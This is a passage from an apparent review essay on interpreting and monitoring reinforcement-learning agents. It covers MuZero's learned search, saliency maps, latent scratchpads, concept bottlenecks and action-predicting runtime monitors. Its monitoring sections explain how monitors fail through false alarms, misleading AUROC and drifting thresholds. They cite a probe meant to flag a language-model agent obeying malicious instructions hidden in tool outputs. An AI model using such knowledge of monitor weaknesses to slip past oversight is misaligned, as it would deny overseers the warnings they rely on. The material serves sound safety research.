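The ball's absence from the decoded images of Breakout may reflect a limitation of the decoder as well as of MuZero. The agent averaged about 359 points, and the player has to keep hitting the ball to score, so its latent state must contain some information about where the ball is going. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out probably adds very little to the decoder's loss. An object's absence from a decoded image is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores it.

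Guei and colleagues also decoded the nodes of a search tree in Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins. The decoded boards were clear for legal positions. The tree also contained a stone placed on an occupied point, and lines of play that continued after Black had won, including one in which White completed a row of five. The decoded boards for such nodes were blurry, but the predicted values still favoured Black. Across 500 games, these values remained accurate for about ten steps beyond the end of the game. A person who took these lines as the agent's expectations would conclude that it doesn't know the rules, although the lines do little harm to its play.

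The researchers explain MuZero's strength by the way the search averages values. Suppose the true value of an action is μ and the i-th evaluation has an error δᵢ. After n evaluations, the average is

μ + (1/n) Σ δᵢ

Averaging partly cancels errors in opposite directions. In Go, values averaged over 15 or 30 steps had much lower error than single values. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within bounds.

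This explanation is plausible, but the researchers measured the averages along games that the agent had played. A search tree also contains unlikely actions, for which He and colleagues found larger errors. The decline in Breakout and Ms. Pacman with very large searches suggests that the errors don't always cancel. Even where they do, averaging helps only the agent, because a person who follows a single line through the tree gets the uncorrected errors.

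### Attention weights and saliency maps

Attention seems easier to read than a latent state because researchers can draw it on top of the agent's input. But the word "attention" is used for both built-in attention layers and saliency maps. An attention layer, like the one in the agents of Mott and colleagues (2019), computes a weight for each region of the image and uses the weights to combine information from those regions. Researchers compute a saliency map afterwards for an ordinary network, for example by blurring one small region at a time and measuring how much the output changes.

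Built-in weights have a clear advantage because they take part in the computation. If a region's weight is zero, nothing from that region passes through the layer. But like Rudin's heat maps, the weights don't show what the network does with the information. In Leela, researchers could tell that a particular attention entry mattered to the choice of move only after cutting it.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 11 papers on agents that play Atari games and found 46 claims based on saliency or attention. Nine of these relied on attention built into the agent. In eight of the nine, researchers used the attention weights to explain the agent's behaviour, but they tested none of those explanations. Researchers had tested three of the 46 claims overall. Some claims could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood"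 it as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues then ran their own tests, including one on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player has to cover a set of passages while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. Because the game is deterministic, the agent might have learned to use the score as a clock to track which part of its route comes next.

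If so, changing the displayed score should disturb both the agent's play and the saliency of the score. The researchers used a version of the game that let them set the score directly, and changed it in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

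They averaged the results over 50 samples of 1,000 steps each. All four changes affected how much reward the agent earned, usually because it died early, and some did far more damage than others. But the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 and was statistically significant in only one case.

The saliency map correctly showed that the score influences the agent, but it didn't help explain how, because it looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly. Tests also failed to support two other popular interpretations of saliency. In Breakout, saliency on a gap in the bricks had suggested that the agent aims at the gap, but the saliency changed when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. In Amidar, the saliency of enemies was almost unrelated to how close they were.

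All of these tests used maps computed afterwards for ordinary convolutional networks. The maps' failure is therefore evidence against a post-hoc tool, and defenders of built-in structure can fairly cite it. The evidence against built-in attention comes from the survey, which shows that researchers had accepted attention-based explanations without checking them.

Later work makes a better case for saliency maps, provided researchers combine them with experiments. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency on each object, averaged it over a fixed set of 50 inputs, and tracked the result during training. Their "attention" is a summary of saliency maps, not a layer in the agent. In Breakout, agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks,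 compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO.

This predicts that changing the bricks should harm the first two algorithms more. When Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, while the others played about as well as before. Recolouring the score and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any agent. The final scores alone would not have shown this weakness, since QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO in the normal game.

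They found a similar link in a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. The agents had some saliency on this ball, and in controlled trials they sometimes went for it. But the method requires researchers to decide in advance which objects count, and it can miss relations such as the distance between a ball and a paddle. The recolouring test shows only that the agents depend on how the bricks look, not what they use the bricks for.

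### A scratchpad with little in it

Language models usually reason by writing words and reading them back. Coconut, a method for reasoning without words, instead feeds the model's final activation vector, called a latent thought, back in as the next input. Coconut's designers suggested that one latent thought could hold several possible next steps at once, and many researchers regard these thoughts as a scratchpad that the model reads from.

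Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, gave such a scratchpad to the language model Qwen3-14B and taught it to choose chess moves. The model first learned from 12,002 positions with written explanations. He then replaced parts of the explanations with four latent thoughts and applied reinforcement learning, giving illegal moves the lowest reward. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61% in the main test.

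To test whether the model had learned to use its scratchpad better, Kshirsagar interfered with its thoughts on 100 positions, before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of legal moves. The figure for undisturbed thoughts after reinforcement learning is 58% here, and he attributes the difference from the earlier figure to normal variation between runs.

| Content of the four thought positions | Before | After |
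|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector, the same for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the usual size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
| Padding in place of the thoughts | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

Replacing the thoughts with noise didn't reduce the share of legal moves, so their content can't have mattered much to legality. The thoughts also barely depended on the board. Thoughts from different boards scored about 0.99 on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. A decoding method that recovered the upcoming piece from the model's written reasoning 94% of the time found almost nothing coherent in the thoughts.

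In the last row, setting the thoughts to zero destroyed the model's play. The model never receives all-zero vectors in normal use, so the collapse more likely reflects an abnormal input than missing information. An analyst who had run only this test would have concluded instead that the scratchpad was essential.

The evidence comes from only one training run and a very weak player. The model matched Stockfish's preferred move only about 9% of the time, and reinforcement learning didn't improve this. A stronger player might have more use for a scratchpad. Kshirsagar also discusses Switch, a similar model for mathematics, where random vectors lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on problems the model had solved. Some latent scratchpads may hold content that matters, so researchers have to test each one.

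### Better training targets

Supporters of built-in structure can reply that these are training failures that designers can correct. For example, if MuZero's simulated states drift from its encoded ones because nothing in the loss prevents it, designers can add a term that does.

The experiments on MuZero support this reply. In MountainCar, de Vries and colleagues added a penalty either for distance between simulated and encoded states or for failing to reconstruct the real state. Both penalties brought the simulated and encoded paths closer together, especially the distance penalty. The agents also learned faster, though neither penalty gave a clear benefit in Cart Pole. When Guei and colleagues varied the weights of their extra losses in Breakout, the consistency loss made the decoded pictures markedly clearer. Average scores stayed between about 331 and 384 with no clear trend, so the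 clearer pictures came with little loss in performance. However, a very large weight on reconstruction sometimes made training unstable.

In the taxi example, a reconstruction loss would push the agent to distinguish the two streets in its latent state. This could help an overseer see that a plan goes down a pedestrian street. But a decoded picture, like a probe, wouldn't show whether the agent uses that information. In agents trained with these losses, the decoded states also became less accurate over longer simulations, so the pictures are least reliable for the most distant part of a plan.

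Changing the training has not yet made the chess scratchpad useful. In the main experiment, reinforcement learning adjusted only the words that came after the thoughts. Kshirsagar tried a version in which each thought was a real word from the model's vocabulary and the training signal could affect which word was chosen. After the same number of training steps, this model made legal moves only 50% of the time, compared with 61% for the original method. But it had started from a lower level, and the technique gives only a biased estimate of how each thought should change. The thoughts may have had nothing to contribute, or the training method may have been too poor to make them useful.

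## Predicting an agent's next moves from its plans or its activations

MuZero's search tree can mislead someone who asks what a different action would have led to, but it may still be useful for predicting what the agent will do next. That is enough for a runtime monitor, a system that watches an agent in use and predicts or flags what it is about to do. If a monitor could tell that a driverless taxi was about to run a red light, someone could stop the taxi without knowing why it was about to do so.

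In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) appear to have made the only direct comparison of explicit plans and hidden activations as ways to predict an agent's actions. They trained agents to play Sokoban, fixed the agents' policies, and then trained separate neural networks, called predictors, to forecast each agent's actions.

### Four agents and two forecasts

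Two of the four agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly. MuZero runs a tree search in its learned world model. Thinker, which Anokhin and Krueger helped to design, also has a learned world model, but it learns how to plan instead of following a fixed search procedure, using extra actions to try out moves in the model. The DRC agent plans implicitly. IMPALA, a convolutional network named after the algorithm that trains it, shows no sign of planning in its behaviour.

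Every predictor received the current state of the board and the action the agent had just chosen. Some also received data from inside the agent:

| Agent | Extra data for the predictor |
|---|---|
| MuZero | The simulated line of play that its search visited most |
| Thinker | All the lines it simulated |
| DRC | The hidden state of its recurrent network |
| IMPALA | The activations of its last convolutional layer |

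In general terms, the predictor estimates

P(f(Hₜ, …, H_T) | Sₜ, Aₜ)

where Sₜ and Aₜ are the current state and action, Hₜ to H_T are the steps from now to the end of the level, and f picks out what the observer wants to know. Chung and colleagues used two versions of f. One was the list of the next five actions, and a forecast counted as correct only if all five were right. The other was 1 if the agent would step on a blue tile within five steps, and 0 if it wouldn't. They scored the tile forecasts by F1, because a predictor can be right most of the time by always answering "no".

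### What the plans and the activations added

The predictor got all of MuZero's next five actions right 40% of the time when given only the board and the current action, and 87% of the time when also given the most visited line.

These figures are easier to interpret as accuracy per action. If the predictor's errors were independent, an accuracy of p per action would give p⁵ for all five, so p would be 0.40^(1/5), or about 83%, without the plan and 0.87^(1/5), or about 97%, with it. Errors probably aren't independent, since a predictor that gets one turn wrong will tend to get the following moves wrong too. But every incorrect forecast contains between one and five wrong actions, so the average accuracy per action must be between 40% and 88% without the plan and between 87% and 97% with it. The plan therefore helps a great deal under almost any assumption about how the errors are distributed.

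MuZero searches again before every move and could change its plan each time, so the high score also shows that it usually sticks to its current plan for at least five steps.

Activations helped much less. Chung and colleagues call the improvement in forecasting actions moderate for both DRC and IMPALA, although their conference slides describe it as minimal for IMPALA. For forecasts about the tile, the explicit planners' simulated moves again helped considerably, while the activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help. The researchers suggest that these two agents ignore the tile because it is irrelevant to solving the level. It is equally irrelevant for MuZero, but MuZero's plan shows its route, so the predictor can check whether that route crosses the tile.

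The plan may contain no information beyond what is on the board. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a study of monitors for language-model agents, states the general principle that if a network computes its activations entirely from information an observer also has, the observer would gain nothing from seeing them if it had unlimited computing power. IMPALA's activations come from the board. MuZero's plan comes from the board and the learned model, apart from any randomness in the search. The increase from 40% to 87% therefore mostly measures the work that the plan saves the predictor, which would otherwise have to learn to imitate a tree search. A larger predictor with more training data might narrow the gap.

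### Running a copy of the agent

Chung and colleagues also tested a method that uses simulation instead of looking inside the agent. The observer trains a model of the environment, places a copy of the agent in it, and lets the copy play ahead. The predictor receives the simulated runs along with the board and the current action. The researchers liken looking inside the agent to reading an animal's neural activity, and simulation to placing the animal in a "matrix-like" environment to see what it does.

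If the model were perfect, the observer would hardly need a predictor. If a simulated copy of the agent stepped on the tile in 30 of 1,000 runs, the probability would be about 3%. This would work even though the agent ignores the tile, because the observer can see the tile in the simulation.

Simulation did best when it had an accurate world model. Its forecasts for DRC and IMPALA were even better than those based on the plans of MuZero and Thinker. This result is awkward for both sides of the dispute. An unstructured agent can be highly predictable without anyone interpreting its network, but the observer needs a good world model, which is one of the parts that supporters of built-in structure would have put in the agent.

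The method depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If one wrong step makes the whole forecast wrong, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time would get about 90% of five-step simulations right, but only 59% if its accuracy per step fell to 90%.

Chung and colleagues tested this dependence in three ways, by using a smaller world model, making the environment partly random, and hiding part of its state from the agent. Forecasts of actions generally degraded less when they were based on explicit plans than when they were based on simulation, but the results for the tile were mixed. The researchers suggest that MuZero and Thinker could adapt to the flawed model's errors because they trained with it. DRC and IMPALA had never encountered such a model, so a copy placed in it may meet situations that lead it to act differently from the real agent.

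A world model can seem accurate and still be a poor basis for warnings about a robot's failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares runs of robot policies simulated in seven world models with reference runs. Models that matched the reference success rate did not always reproduce how the policy failed. In one example, the robot failed while putting an object down, but the model predicted that it would fail while carrying the object. A monitor based on that model would correctly warn of a failure but misstate when and how it would happen.

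A world model can also support a simpler check. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes runtime verifiers that predict the next observation and compare it with the one that arrives. A large mismatch suggests that the action didn't have the expected effect. The verifier doesn't need to simulate far ahead, but it can detect a problem only after it has started.

### Was the comparison fair to activations?

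Chung and colleagues compared plans with activations, but only the plans were in a form that suited the predictor. Three features of the experiment favoured the explicit planners.

The researchers replaced MuZero's usual world model with one trained with an added loss for reproducing the visible state of the board. Training had therefore already made the agent's plans more readable than those of an ordinary MuZero agent. This may not matter much for predicting actions, since a list of actions needs no decoding. The errors that He and colleagues found for unlikely actions would also do little harm, because the most visited line consists of moves the agent favours. The replacement could matter more for predicting the tile, because the predictor needs to know which squares the agent will cross.

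The DRC agent trained for only 25 million steps, compared with 250 million for the agent Bush and colleagues studied and 2 billion for the one in which Taufeeque and colleagues found the path channels. In an earlier study of the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues report that the benefit of extra thinking time, which they treat as a sign of planning, emerged within the first 70 million steps. An agent that stopped at 25 million may have had only a partly developed plan to read.

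The predictor also had to find that plan on its own in the whole hidden state, learning which of the thousands of numbers mattered. Chung and colleagues ran the comparison before anyone had published the path channels, which store planned moves square by square. Two of the three researchers, Chung and Krueger, later worked with Bush on the study that used probes to find the DRC agent's plan.

Nobody appears to have rerun the comparison with those probes or with the path channels. Both groups have cited it for a different finding, that DRC agents play Sokoban at least as well as MuZero. So in this game, the agent with the more readable plan was not the stronger player.

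The closest thing to a rerun is an experiment in an appendix by Bush and colleagues. They trained linear probes on a whole layer of their DRC agent to predict the action it would take at each step from 1 to 10 steps ahead. These probes beat probes of the raw board, but not by much, and did especially poorly compared with the much smaller probes for single squares.

The DRC agent's plan gives a direction for each square, not a timed list of actions. Suppose the plan includes one route to push a box left and another to push a second box down. An observer who can see both routes knows most of what the agent will do in the level, but may not know its next five moves, because the agent could start with either box. Bush and colleagues say that it is usually unclear which planned path the agent will follow first.

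The same difference appears in Taufeeque and colleagues' probes. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4%, compared with 72.3% for the agent's own directions, but the five-action test is about the agent's moves. The network's next-action channels cover only a single step, so they aren't enough to predict five actions.

Path channels could still allow a better predictor. It could start at the agent's square, read the direction in the short-term channels, move one square that way, and repeat four times. It would have trouble when the agent crosses the same square twice or changes its plan on the way. For the tile, it would only need to check whether an agent-movement channel is active on the tile's square. This may be harder than Bush and colleagues' results suggest. Their probes identify the squares that the agent will never visit again with an F1 score of about 0.98, but a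 probe of the raw board scores 0.90 on the same task by answering "never" almost everywhere, since the agent never returns to most squares. Their probes also cover the rest of the level, not just the next five steps.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that an ordinary predictor can use an explicit plan much more easily than raw activations, but only weak evidence about how well researchers could predict the moves of a fully trained DRC agent now that they know where its plan is.

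### Why an accurate monitor can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a taxi company wants a warning whenever a taxi is about to enter a pedestrian street, and that this is true at one check in every 1,000. The monitor detects 95% of these cases and raises a false alarm at 3% of the other checks. In 100,000 checks, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi about to enter a pedestrian street | 95 | 5 |
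| Taxi not about to enter one | 2,997 | 96,903 |

The monitor is right 97% of the time, but only 95 of its 3,092 alarms are real, or about one in 33. A human supervisor would soon learn to ignore it. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be more accurate, at 99.9%, but useless. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real.

Chung and colleagues warn about false alarms too. Their F1 score accounts for them, but it also depends on how common the event is. In the taxi example, the F1 score is 0.06, but the same monitor would score 0.96 if half of all checks came just before a taxi entered a pedestrian street. A good score on a tile that the agent often crosses is therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor would predict rare accidents.

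False alarms also accumulate because a monitor checks an agent many times. If each check has a false-alarm probability p and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao gives the example of a 5% false-alarm rate per check, which becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks and 64% over twenty. At 3% per check, about 78% of safe 50-step episodes would contain a false alarm. Successive checks of one agent probably make similar errors, which would lower this figure, but an engineer would have to measure the rate over whole episodes to know.

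Gao also shows that AUROC, a common measure of monitors, can hide the problem. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen unsafe case higher than a randomly chosen safe one. In one test, a monitor used a language-model agent's activations to predict whether the agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in data that its tools returned. The monitor had a high AUROC, 0.92, but with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed in at least one of ten attempts.

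Such a result is possible because AUROC averages over all thresholds. If every unsafe case scores higher than 92% of the safe cases but lower than the other 8%, AUROC is 0.92. Any threshold low enough to flag an unsafe case will also flag that 8%, so a company that can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of safe cases will catch no unsafe cases.

The test had fewer unsafe cases than Gao's minimum of 40, and the monitors in two of his other tests did much better. Those monitors combined activations with the text visible to an observer. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms, they detected 64% of high-stakes inputs in one test and 72% of the model's upcoming refusals in the other. Gao concludes that a good probe score doesn't establish that the resulting alarms are usable, not that activation monitors fail.

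It also takes a lot of data to set a strict threshold. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most α, an engineer needs at least

m = log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

independent safe cases, even when using the highest score among them as the threshold. For a rate of 5%, m is 59. For the 0.1% that the taxi company needs, it is about 3,000. Fifty checks of one journey don't count as 50 independent cases, so the company would need about 3,000 safe journeys before it could trust the threshold, and many unsafe ones to find out what the monitor detects.

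### Warning in time to act

Chung and colleagues forecast five steps ahead. In Sokoban, that is enough to keep a box from getting stuck in a corner, but for a taxi that selects ten actions a second, five steps last only half a second. A useful monitor has to give a warning early enough for the intended response.

Monitors that warn earlier usually raise more false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines two warning signs, an unusual observation and high uncertainty in the robot's proposed actions. When the monitor required both signs, it still predicted 91% of failures and raised far fewer false alarms than when either sign was enough. The researchers recommend the either-sign rule where a failure could injure someone, because it detects more failures and detects them sooner.

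The monitor's computation uses up some of the warning time. In *ReAP* (2026), a robot policy took about 67 milliseconds to run, while the monitors compared took between 10 and 776 milliseconds, so the policy could run eleven times before the slowest monitor finished. Reading a plan or a probe is fast because the agent has already done most of the computation. Simulation is slower because the observer has to run both the world model and a copy of the agent for every future step.

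A warning must also allow a useful response. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates robot monitors together with the interventions their alarms trigger. It restores the robot to an earlier state, tries different interventions from there, and compares the resources needed to complete the task. A correct alarm can have little value if the robot can no longer recover, or if the intervention does more harm than the failure would have. Gao cites a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 that could reduce an agent's success when its alarms triggered interventions.

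### Events the agent has no reason to represent

The blue tile is one example of the many events that matter to people but don't affect the agent's reward. An agent may have no representation of such an event for a probe to find, just as the taxi couldn't tell a pedestrian street from an ordinary one. A monitor that relies only on activations is then weakest when the reward omits something people care about, which is also when they most need it.

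An explicit plan helps if it shows enough of the future for someone else to check it. An ordinary MuZero agent's plan may not show enough. Chung and colleagues' replacement model had to reproduce the visible board, so training encouraged it to keep details that don't affect the reward.

*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) monitors robot policies that turn images and instructions into movements. It trains linear probes on a policy's activations to estimate how much of the task remains. During use, the monitor compares this estimate with the progress expected at that point and raises an alarm when the robot has fallen too far behind. The probes learn only from successful runs, so the method needs no examples of failure, which are often hard to collect. It also adds very little computation. But the monitor tracks only progress, so it would not raise an alarm if a robot knocked over a vase and still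 finished on schedule.

### When conditions change

Most recent monitors of this kind track language-model agents or robots that learned from demonstrations. Few studies test probes as monitors of agents trained by reinforcement learning, and the probes in those studies mostly detect something about the situation rather than forecast the agent's moves.

Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion (2024), in *Know Your Enemy*, trained classifiers to detect when a game-playing agent faced an opponent that was trying to exploit its weaknesses. Classifiers that followed a game over time were about 98% accurate, even when they made a prediction at every step, and classifiers that read the agent's own activations were similarly accurate. Reacting to the warnings raised the win rate against these opponents by about 17%. This is encouraging evidence that activations can reveal a change in conditions early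 enough to respond, at least for the kinds of opponents the classifier was trained on.

High accuracy can also come from the narrow range of situations an agent normally gets into. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tests whether reinforcement-learning policies keep track of the hidden state of a small machine that is part of their task. It scores probes by

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

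where "majority" is the accuracy of always naming the most common state. If the machine is in one state 80% of the time, a probe that is right 90% of the time has a recovery of only 0.5. Even this correction isn't enough, because a trained agent may keep the machine in a few easily recognised states. The study therefore also tests probes on random play, which reaches states the agent usually avoids. A monitor needs the same kind of test, since an agent that is about to do something unusual is likely to be in an unusual state.

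Thresholds can fail when conditions change, even if the probe still ranks cases well. In Gao's test with malicious instructions, thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20% on new cases. Those cases came from the same benchmark, so a company that moved its taxis to another city could expect a larger error. It would have to collect safe journeys there and reset the threshold, and until then it wouldn't know how often the monitor was wrong.

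## Training agents to be easier to interpret

Probes and monitors work with whatever representations training produces. Researchers can also change the training to make an agent's representations easier to read, while still letting the agent find its own solution. The extra losses that made MuZero's latent states more legible are a mild example. The methods in the table constrain the network's form more, and differ in how much people decide beforehand.

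| Method | What people fix in advance | What training determines |
|---|---|---|
| Connection penalty | A cost for each connection, higher for longer ones | Which modules form and what they do |
| Named concept bottleneck | The concepts, and labels for some examples | How to recognise the concepts, and which actions they lead to |
| Clustered bottleneck | The number of clusters | What each cluster contains, and which action it leads to |
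| Gradient routing | Which examples may change which part of the network | How each part does its job |

### Penalising long connections

In a fully connected network, any input can affect any action by many routes. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, gave every unit a position on a flat map and made long connections expensive. They added this term to the training loss:

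L_cc = λ Σ log((d − d_s)·|w| + 1)

The sum runs over all connections, where w is a connection's weight, d is the distance between the units it joins, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The distance between units in neighbouring layers ranges from 1 to about 1.41, and d_s is 0.95, so the longest connections count about nine times as much as the shortest. The logarithm makes the penalty lower for a few strong connections than for many weak ones. Leaving distance aside, two weights of 1 add 2·log 2, or about 1.39, while a single weight of 2 adds log 3, or about 1.10.

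The training program also swaps the positions of important units within a layer when this lowers the loss, which makes useful connections shorter. Late in training, it deletes the weakest connections and then continues without the penalty.

The agents moved around tiny grids. In two tasks, they had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, in two or three dimensions. In the third, they had to go to the correct key out of two. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 units and received coordinates instead of images. As the penalty grew, separate modules formed for movement along each axis. By that point, average reward had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the obstacle tasks but only 0.8% in the key task. Training took 17% longer, though the final networks had at most about a tenth as many parameters.

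Some of this clarity came from the networks doing less of the task. With stronger penalties, the networks in the obstacle tasks relied more and more on the position of the goal, until they ignored the obstacles entirely. Such a network is easy to interpret, but it has dropped the part of the task that a safety engineer would care about most.

To find modules without relying on diagrams, Soligo and colleagues adapted the Louvain algorithm, which groups units that are more strongly connected than chance would predict. The standard version often split a module between layers, so they merged neighbouring groups for as long as this raised the sum of two scores. One score is isolation:

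I = W_int / (W_int + W_ext)

W_int is the total size of the weights inside a module, and W_ext is the total size of the weights crossing its boundary. The other score measures how well the groups match a second grouping based on which units' activations rise and fall together.

They then tested the modules by intervention. Setting all of one module's weights to −50 reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in the three-dimensional task. In the key task, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 95%. With a weaker penalty, the modules were less separate, and disabling one reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

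These tests show which actions a module controls. For a well-isolated module, this follows largely from the wiring, because a module that connects only to the forward and backward outputs can't directly affect anything else. The tests reveal little about how the module selects an action. They also use −50, an extreme value that the network would never otherwise have.

The method was more revealing in the video game Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Soligo and colleagues reduced a network of 435 parameters to 37, and it still scored perfectly. In these small networks, they could see strong connections from the position of the opponent's paddle. The computer opponent keeps its paddle level with the ball, so an agent can follow the paddle instead of the ball. But the agent will fail if the opponent plays differently. When they removed that input and retrained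 the agents, the scores were only slightly worse. Other researchers had already used a concept bottleneck to find this flaw.

### Named concepts in the decision path

A concept bottleneck is a layer through which all decisions must pass and whose units stand for named concepts. The policy becomes

π(s) = f(g(s))

where g estimates the concepts from the observation s, and f selects an action from the concepts alone. If g reports that a door is closed, f can't look at the image to check.

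*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents called SCoBots, which have two such layers. The first lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour. The second computes relations between them, such as distance and speed, using functions that people chose. A small neural network learns to choose actions based on these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree. Although the tree imitates the network, Rudin's objection to imitations doesn't apply, because the tree itself plays the game.

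SCoBots and ordinary convolutional agents trained on Pong both relied on the opponent's paddle, although heat maps of what influenced the convolutional agents' moves had suggested sensible reasons. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but kept it active, a convolutional agent couldn't even catch the ball. They corrected the flaw in SCoBots by removing the opponent's position from the distance relation and retraining.

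This is a strong example of how readable parts can help. Anyone could have hidden the opponent from an ordinary agent, but they would have needed a reason to try. The bottleneck didn't prevent the flaw, and an expert still had to recognise it as one.

In nine Atari games, SCoBots scored about as well as or better than convolutional agents, averaged over three training runs. The comparison favours SCoBots, because they received object descriptions from a tool that reads the game's memory, while the convolutional agents had to learn from the screen. Experts had also removed concepts that they considered irrelevant.

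### Labels and the choice of concepts

Most tasks have no game memory to read, so someone has to label examples of each concept. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this work in *LICORICE*. An earlier method used between 1 million and 15 million labels per task, and LICORICE used between 300 and 5,000. In Pong, the earlier method used 10 million labels and LICORICE used 5,000. At ten seconds per label, a person working without a break would need more than three years to label the examples for the earlier method and about 14 hours for LICORICE.

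LICORICE alternates between training g on labelled examples and training f with g frozen, so that the labels keep up with the situations the improving agent reaches. It skips many neighbouring frames, which are nearly identical, and spends its labels where several copies of g disagree. With N copies, the disagreement about a state s is

α(s) = 1 − (share of the N copies that give the most common answer)

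If three of five copies answer "open" and two answer "closed", α is 0.4.

In all five tasks, LICORICE earned at least 99% of the reward earned by agents that received the true concepts. Those agents also had a bottleneck, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the bottleneck reduces reward. Ye and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the labeller. With its labels, agents earned 83% and 88% of the true-concept agents' reward in two grid worlds, but less than 25% in the other three tasks. Newer models may label more accurately.

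Ye and colleagues tested whether concepts affect behaviour by disturbing the concept values, which lowered the reward, and then correcting them one at a time. The reward recovered as they corrected more concepts. In one example, changing only the unit that represented whether a door was open changed the agent's action.

Designers also have to decide which concepts to include. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automated this choice. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward expected after action a in state s. For two states, the method computes the largest difference in Q for any action:

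D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

It then looks for a limited set of concepts that separates the states with large differences. If ε is the largest D between any two states that the chosen concepts can't tell apart, the value lost by using only those concepts is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

This bound is 20,000ε when γ is 0.99, so it is rarely useful as a numerical guarantee. When the concept values were always correct, the concepts the method chose beat the alternatives in four of five tasks, by 5% to 159%, but did poorly in Pong.

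Even well-chosen concepts could limit performance. In Cart Pole, scored from 0 to 100, two concepts allowed a score of at most 38. Three concepts allowed 77 if g was 95% accurate, but only 43 if it was 85% accurate. In an insulin-dosing simulator, even 95% accuracy was too low for near-optimal results.

The method also misses whatever the reward omits. In the taxi example, D between the ordinary street and the pedestrian one is zero, so nothing in the method would favor selecting "pedestrian street", the concept an overseer most needs.

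### Clusters without names

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, avoided labels altogether. He trained agents normally, froze the part of each network that processes the board, and grouped its activations into 64 clusters. A new policy then learned to play while receiving only the number of the nearest cluster:

c = argminₖ ‖h − μₖ‖

Here h is the list of 128 activations for the current position, and μₖ is the centre of cluster k. The agents played Go on a 7×7 board against GnuGo, an open-source program. Pravetz also tried the method on Breakout.

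| Agent | Measure | Without bottleneck | With bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Go | Win rate | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| DQN, Go | Win rate | 54.5% | 64.1% |
| PPO, Breakout | Reward per life | 15.1 | 0.3 |
| DQN, Breakout | Reward per life | 9.8 | 0.5 |

The DQN agent's apparent improvement in Go is probably an artifact of the test, in which the version without a bottleneck still made some random moves. In Breakout, the bottleneck reduced both agents to roughly the level of random play. Pravetz explains that the right move depends on the ball's velocity, which a cluster of similar-looking frames doesn't capture.

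The result in Go is weaker than it looks because GnuGo is a poor test on such a small board. A third agent's policy won 98% of its games even though its network put every position into the same cluster, so a high win rate doesn't show that the 64 clusters capture strategy.

Pravetz also tested whether the clusters cause behaviour by replacing the cluster number with a different one 2,500 times. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of cases. But the policy's only input is the cluster number, so the clusters were bound to determine its moves. The figure mainly measures how often two clusters lead to different moves.

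His ablation test is more informative. He replaced the agent's move with a random legal one whenever a particular cluster came up. For cluster 16, which covered 15.4% of positions, this reduced the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. For the most common cluster, which covered 33%, the win rate fell only to 90.6%, so a component's frequency is a poor guide to its importance. Someone would still have to study the positions in cluster 16 to find out why it matters. Repeating the clustering from different random starting points also produced substantially different groups, so an explanation written for one set of clusters may not fit another.

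### Routing the learning signal

A designer can also reserve part of a network for a particular behaviour. During training, a signal called the gradient passes backwards through the network and determines how each weight changes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply this signal by values that depend on the training example:

δ_v = Σ α_vu · δ_u · ∂u/∂v

Here δ_v is the signal at one point v in the network, and the sum covers every point u that uses v's output. If every α is 1, training proceeds as usual. An α of 0 blocks the signal, so the example can't change the weights behind that connection. The α values don't affect the network's forward calculation.

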